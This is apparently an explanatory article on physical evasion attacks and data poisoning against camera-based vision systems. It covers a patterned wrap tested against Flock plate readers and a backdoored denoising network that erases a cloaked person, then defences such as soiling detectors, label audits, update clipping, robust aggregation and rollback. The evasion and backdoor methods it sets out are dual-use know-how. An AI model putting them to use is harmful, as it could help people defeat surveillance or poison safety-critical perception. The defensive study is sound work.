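In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security firm SIXCYBER, tested a patterned car wrap against a camera from Flock, which sells licence-plate readers to US police. With help from the YouTube channel Donut Media, Swearingen wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris and drove it past the camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, and that the wheels had caused difficulty. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) notes that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

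In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported weaker results. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it would not save a photo below 75% confidence. The camera still detected the car when only the body was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

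The test used real hardware and a commercial system, but it doesn't establish that the pattern caused the result. Covering the windows removes features that a detector may rely on, so a plain grey wrap might have worked too. The reports don't mention such a comparison. They also don't give the number of passes, the distance or the confidence for the fully wrapped car. Repeated passes with an unwrapped car would also be important, because these cameras make mistakes without any attack. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a report from the town of Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, though reading plates is a different task from detecting vehicles.

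Most of the other evidence is digital and comes from Swearingen. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports Swearingen's claim that the patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms tested. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that the 31.7 million tests behind the patterns were digital, and quotes Swearingen as still searching for one pattern that works across many models. It also reports a crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing that had raised more than $40,000, so Swearingen has a financial interest in the result. Carscoops, Jalopnik and Cluley include no response from Flock.

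The day before the Def Con test, Schneier (2026) warned in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing, and that a software update could defeat even a tested one. Swearingen seems to share the second concern and keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't train their models on them.

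The wrap was an evasion attack and would work poorly for data poisoning. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a successful wrap also prevents the camera from saving a photo, so the car would never enter a training set built from saved photos. If the wrap failed, the car's photo would enter the training set, most likely with the correct label.

### Attacking without access to files

The results for T-SEA and the commercial cars suggest that physical conditions defeat many carefully designed patterns. This matters less for poisoning than for evasion. An evasion pattern has to exploit what a trained network already responds to, and a small distortion can spoil it. In poisoning, training adapts the network to the object as the camera recorded it, including the blur and colour errors. In experiments by Dao and colleagues, mislabelled photographs of real sunglasses planted a far more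 reliable backdoor than pictures with sunglasses pasted in digitally.

A physical attacker has much less control over which frames the company collects and how it labels them. With correct labels, the real sunglasses worked for only a few pairs of people.

A physical attacker doesn't have to break into anything and leaves no altered file to find. A camera can protect a photograph from undetected digital edits with a cryptographic signature. It calculates a short digest of the file and signs the digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has changed, because altering even one pixel changes the digest. If a company's cameras had signed the original images, it could check the signatures before training and detect brown pixels added to road images or faint edits to portraits.

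The signature check would not detect a billboard beside a traffic light, sunglasses on a face or mud on a lens. The resulting photographs are authentic, because the camera recorded them and nobody has changed the files since. A signature shows where a file came from and that it is intact, but not whether somebody arranged the scene to mislead a model.

Attackers can also target the camera's own image processing. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, planted a backdoor in the kind of neural network that some newer cameras use to remove noise or rain from images. When a person wears a cloak with a particular repeated pattern, the network replaces them with a plausible background. To plant the backdoor, the researchers filmed someone moving in the cloak, cut the cloak out of the footage and pasted it into other training images, with the empty background as the correct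 result. The repeated pattern helps the network recognise the cloak despite folds and changes of distance.

In tests with a real cloak, a leading object detector never detected the person wearing it, and the altered images deceived 73% of volunteers. A passer-by could not plant this backdoor. The main version assumes an attacker who controls the network's training, such as a dishonest supplier, and a weaker version assumes one who can alter up to 10% of the training data. The processing happens before the camera saves the picture, and the attack assumes that the camera does not keep the raw sensor data. If the camera signed the finished picture, the signature would be valid even though the person was missing from the picture.

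## Keeping corrupted frames out of training

A camera's signature can show that nobody has edited a frame, but a company that trains a model on frames from its devices also needs to check what the frames show and how they would affect the model. Suppose a delivery drone records two bad frames. In one, a greasy smear hides a stop sign, and the drone has labelled the frame "no sign". The other is sharp and correctly labelled "speed limit", but an attacker has stuck a yellow square on the sign, hoping that the model will learn the square as a trigger. Many checks would reject the smeared frame but not the one with the yellow square.

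### Detecting a dirty or blocked lens

A mark on the lens reduces contrast in the same part of every frame, so software can look for an area where brightness consistently varies less than in its surroundings. If brightness would normally vary by 40 levels during a drone flight, a mark with an opacity of 0.3 reduces that to 28, and a fully opaque mark reduces it to zero. This method works poorly for a hovering drone or a fixed security camera, because the scene hardly changes. Software can also look for missing edges, but fog weakens edges too, and a blank wall has none.

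Neural networks can instead learn to recognize dirt on the lens. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář and colleagues, 2019) presented one that detects opaque and transparent dirt on the cameras around a car. Its images became part of WoodScape, a 2019 dataset from four wide-angle car cameras. The dataset includes outlines of objects in over 10,000 images and covers nine tasks, including dirt detection. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divided the image into tiles and estimated how much of each tile was dirty. The part of the network that made these estimates was about ten times as fast as one that classified every pixel, which matters on a car's small computer.

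Dirty lenses are rare in ordinary recordings, so *Let's Get Dirty* (2021) used an image generator to produce more examples, which improved detection accuracy by 18%. In *Soiling Detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that classifying each pixel was more accurate than classifying tiles. They also found imprecise annotations in WoodScape's dirt images and overlap between the training and test data, so accuracy figures based on the original dataset may be too high.

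These detectors would probably catch the smeared frame but miss the yellow square, since the picture containing it is clear. They could also miss a film that bends light, since it ideally shifts the view without dirtying the image.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Detecting poor visibility has proved difficult on real roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires driver supervision, relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating this software in October 2024.

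NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026. It counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine.

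NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on the day it closed the first stage. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this analysis as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, and NHTSA's opening document lists six more incidents that may be related. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of them. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, and no recall seems to have followed.

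The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), lists what an outsider would need to know to judge such a detector. NHTSA asks how often the software correctly detected poor visibility, missed it or falsely reported it, and where Tesla set the threshold. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training and test data, and whether changes to reduce false alarms affected the number of missed detections. A company that filters training frames faces the same choice of threshold.

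The investigation concerns warnings to drivers, and none of its documents suggests that anyone attacked the cameras. The letter focuses on conditions the car cannot clear by itself, though it also includes questions about a December 2024 update to camera cleaning and the handling of blocked views. If a company filtered its training data with a detector that had similar weaknesses, many obscured frames would stay in the data.

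Drivers can also have a reason to block a lens. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked in September whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards for when the cabin camera is obstructed.

### Comparing cameras and other sensors

If one of two cameras with overlapping views has a smear on its lens, their images of the shared area will differ. With three cameras, software can usually identify the one with the smear. The comparison could also expose a light-bending film, because the shifted view would no longer line up with the other cameras' views. It would not expose the yellow square, since every camera would record it on the sign.

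A different kind of sensor can reveal errors that all the cameras share. Radar works through fog and dust, so it can detect a vehicle that a camera has missed. It could also reveal when stereo cameras have misjudged the distance to a striped wall. But it can't read a sign or distinguish a red light from a green one, so it offers little protection against the billboards or the yellow square.

Tesla gave up this comparison when it moved to cameras alone. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's earlier answers had also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, errors that radar might have exposed.

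A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. In the simulated obstacle-avoidance attack on drones, the distance sensor worked correctly and still supplied the misleading label. The safest response is to keep frames with conflicting readings out of training until someone has looked at them, but this does not catch corrupted frames on which the sensors agree.

### What filtering costs

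One option is to discard every frame that looks obscured. Suppose a company has 10,000 frames, of which 200 are naturally obscured by rain, fog or mud. Its filter removes 95% of the obscured frames and 3% of the clear ones.

| Frames | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Clear | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |
| Total | 10,000 | 484 | 9,516 |

The share of obscured frames falls from 2% to about 0.1%, which would be a good result if all 200 were poisoned. Here they showed ordinary bad weather, so the model now trains on very few examples of the conditions in which it most needs training. The experiments with electrical interference suggest that this matters, since detectors performed better on striped images after training on correctly labelled ones.

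The filter does not detect the yellow square, so if an attacker adds 100 sharp frames containing it, the filter treats them like other clear frames and removes about three. The poisoned frames' share of the training set rises slightly, from 0.99% to 1.01%, because the filter removes a larger proportion of the other frames.

An attacker might use the filter to keep a company's model bad at one new junction. They could keep dirtying the lens of a camera there, and the filter would discard the frames the model could have learned from.

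A better approach is to set obscured frames aside and have people label them. At half a minute each, the 484 frames in the example would take about four hours. A fleet that collected 10 million frames would need about 4,000 hours at the same rates, so the company would probably have to review only a sample. The labels also need a "not visible" option, so that the training software can ignore an area hidden by a smear instead of treating it as "no sign".

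### Auditing the labels

A label audit targets dirty-label poisoning, whether the wrong label came from a dishonest supplier or from the drone's own mistake. If a fraction *f* of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* frames contains at least one of them is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the smallest attack with traffic cones, 20 of 3,626 training images were poisoned, so *f* was about 0.55%. An audit of 100 images would have had a 42% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and an audit of 500 would have had a 94% chance. The auditor would still have to notice the error and recognise it as more than a careless mistake.

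Auditors also need to see the images the model trains on. An audit of the full-size originals would have missed the version of the cone attack in which the wrong bend appeared only after the image was shrunk.

A company can audit labels more efficiently by concentrating on frames where a different model disagrees with the label, since the model that produced the label will tend to repeat its own mistake. If the drone recognises a sign in later frames, tracing the sign back through earlier ones can also expose a false "no sign" label.

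None of this catches clean-label poisoning, because there is no wrong label to find. To detect it, the company could count how often each object appears with each label. In the simulated billboard attack, the picture of a cat appeared only beside red lights, and in the drone example the yellow square appears only on speed-limit signs. But many harmless things also appear together, such as red lights and queues of cars, so a person would have to decide which associations make sense. The count would also miss any object the software can't recognise.

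A company can have difficulty finding particular events in a large collection of its own recordings. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's problem involved crash records rather than training labels, but a company searching for poisoned frames could have the same difficulty.

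### Limiting each update

Some corrupted frames will pass every check, so a company can also limit how far any batch of frames moves the model. A common method, called clipping, shortens an update Δ if it is longer than a limit *C*:

Δ_clipped = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

If the smeared frames produce an update of length 8 and the limit is 2, the software clips the update to a quarter of its length and keeps its direction. Clipping reduces the damage from a single batch with many wrong labels, but it also slows legitimate learning, for example when a drone first encounters snow.

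An attacker can stay below the clipping limit and still shift the model by repeating small updates. For example, ten updates of length 2 in the same direction move it by 20. Checking whether successive updates point the same way, as in the detector for face templates, can expose some of these slow attacks. Clean-label frames often produce small updates, so clipping may have no effect on the yellow square. For models that adapt without labels, mixing stored and current normalisation values limits each change in a similar way.

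In federated learning, clipping is most useful against attackers who control a device's software. They can enlarge a malicious update before sending it, and according to Wingarz and colleagues, one compromised device can sometimes poison the shared model in a single round. Someone who only puts a sticker on a sign cannot enlarge the update, because the drone computes it normally.

### Why the median fails when many drones see the same scene

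Averaging lets one extreme update pull the shared model towards it. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that gives outliers less influence. One of the simplest rules takes the median (the middle value) of the changes proposed for each parameter.

| Situation | Proposed changes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone has a smeared lens | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
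| Three drones photographed the same manipulated sign | 1.0, 1.1, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| One drone has met fog | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If one of the five drones has a smeared lens, the outlier doubles the mean but doesn't shift the median. But if three of them have photographed the same manipulated sign, the median is a poisoned value. It is then worse than the mean, which still includes the values from the two drones that photographed only ordinary signs.

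Robust aggregation normally assumes that attackers control a minority of the devices. This is often reasonable when an attacker has to break into each drone separately. But a manipulated sign on a busy route can influence most of the drones in an area without a break-in, and those drones then send unaltered updates based on what they learned from it. The protection is incomplete even against ordinary digital attackers, since Wingarz and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded despite aggregation designed to tolerate malicious devices.

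The last row shows a drawback similar to that of filtering. The drone that encountered fog has learned something useful, but the median discards it as an outlier. This is serious because, as Belgoumri and colleagues point out, the datasets on different devices often aren't comparable in size, diversity or distribution. A device may be unusual simply because of where it operates.

The server could group drones by area before taking the median. If the three drones that photographed the manipulated sign share an area, they contribute a single value, their median of 5.1. The other two drones, from two different areas, contribute 1.0 and 1.1, so the median across the three areas is 1.1. This would work only while manipulated scenes affected a minority of areas, and the server would have to know roughly where each drone had been.

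Privacy measures can also make it harder to filter out corrupted updates. Secure aggregation, which Wingarz and colleagues list among the countermeasures, combines the devices' updates without revealing them individually. A server that receives only the sum can't calculate the median or identify the drone with the smeared lens, unless the devices perform those checks inside the protected calculation, which usually takes more computing resources.

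### Testing on protected data

Before releasing a retrained model, the company can test it on images that are never used for training and that outsiders can't influence, and hold it back if it does worse than the old model. This is the best check against general degradation, whatever the cause. A model that had learned from hundreds of smeared frames to miss stop signs would probably fail the test, even if nobody had noticed the smear.

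An overall accuracy score can hide the damage. If 2% of the test images show poor visibility, a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most two percentage points. The company should therefore report accuracy on those images separately, and include enough of them to make the result reliable. At 80% accuracy, chance alone typically shifts the result by about four points with 100 such images, but by only about 1.3 points with 1,000.

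The test images should also come from different places and times than the training frames. A protected set recorded along the same streets as the training data could contain the attacker's billboards, still showing the picture that matched each light, and the poisoned network would then score well. Staff can reduce this risk by photographing their own signs, both plain and with ordinary stickers or dirt.

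Protected tests rarely reveal a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. Backdoors that respond to many similar objects are easier to find. A small test with hats and headbands would have raised suspicion about the bandana backdoor in face recognition, but a test with other sunglasses would probably have missed the more specific sunglasses backdoor. A yellow square of a particular size might be just as hard to find by trial and error.

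A device that learns by itself could run a small test of this kind before keeping each update. The palm-sized drone needed about a tenth of a second per pass through its training images. Testing on a set of the same size should take less time, since it skips the calculations that change the model. The drone would need extra memory for the test images and a copy of the old parameters.

### Restoring an earlier model

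If an error appears after release, the company can restore a version of the model saved before the poisoning. This completely undoes the change to the parameters, unlike cleaning the lens. Rollback doesn't detect poisoning, so it can't help against a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

The company first has to find out when the poison entered. Suppose it releases a version every week and finds that version 10 misreads a stop sign with a yellow square on it. It can test earlier versions on the same sign, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. This finds the first faulty version in at most four tests, as long as every later version has the fault too. If that is version 4, the company restores version 3, which removes the poison but also loses seven weeks of useful learning.

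Getting the old version onto every device may take longer than finding it. A drone in storage could keep the poisoned model for months, and Wingarz and colleagues note that it is especially hard to keep updates consistent when devices run different models or different organisations maintain them. Devices that learn by themselves need their own saved copy. A drone that has adapted to a smeared lens could then restore its original normalisation values as soon as someone wipes the lens, instead of waiting for clear frames to correct them. On phones, new face captures expire, which works like an automatic rollback. If a drone is lost, it can't be restored, and investigators may have only the updates it sent back in flight, as in *FIRA*.

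Restoring the model leaves the poisoned frames in the company's archive. If the company retrains version 3 on the same frames, the fault will probably return. To prevent this, the company needs a record of which frames went into each version and where they came from, so that it can remove every picture of the manipulated sign before training again.
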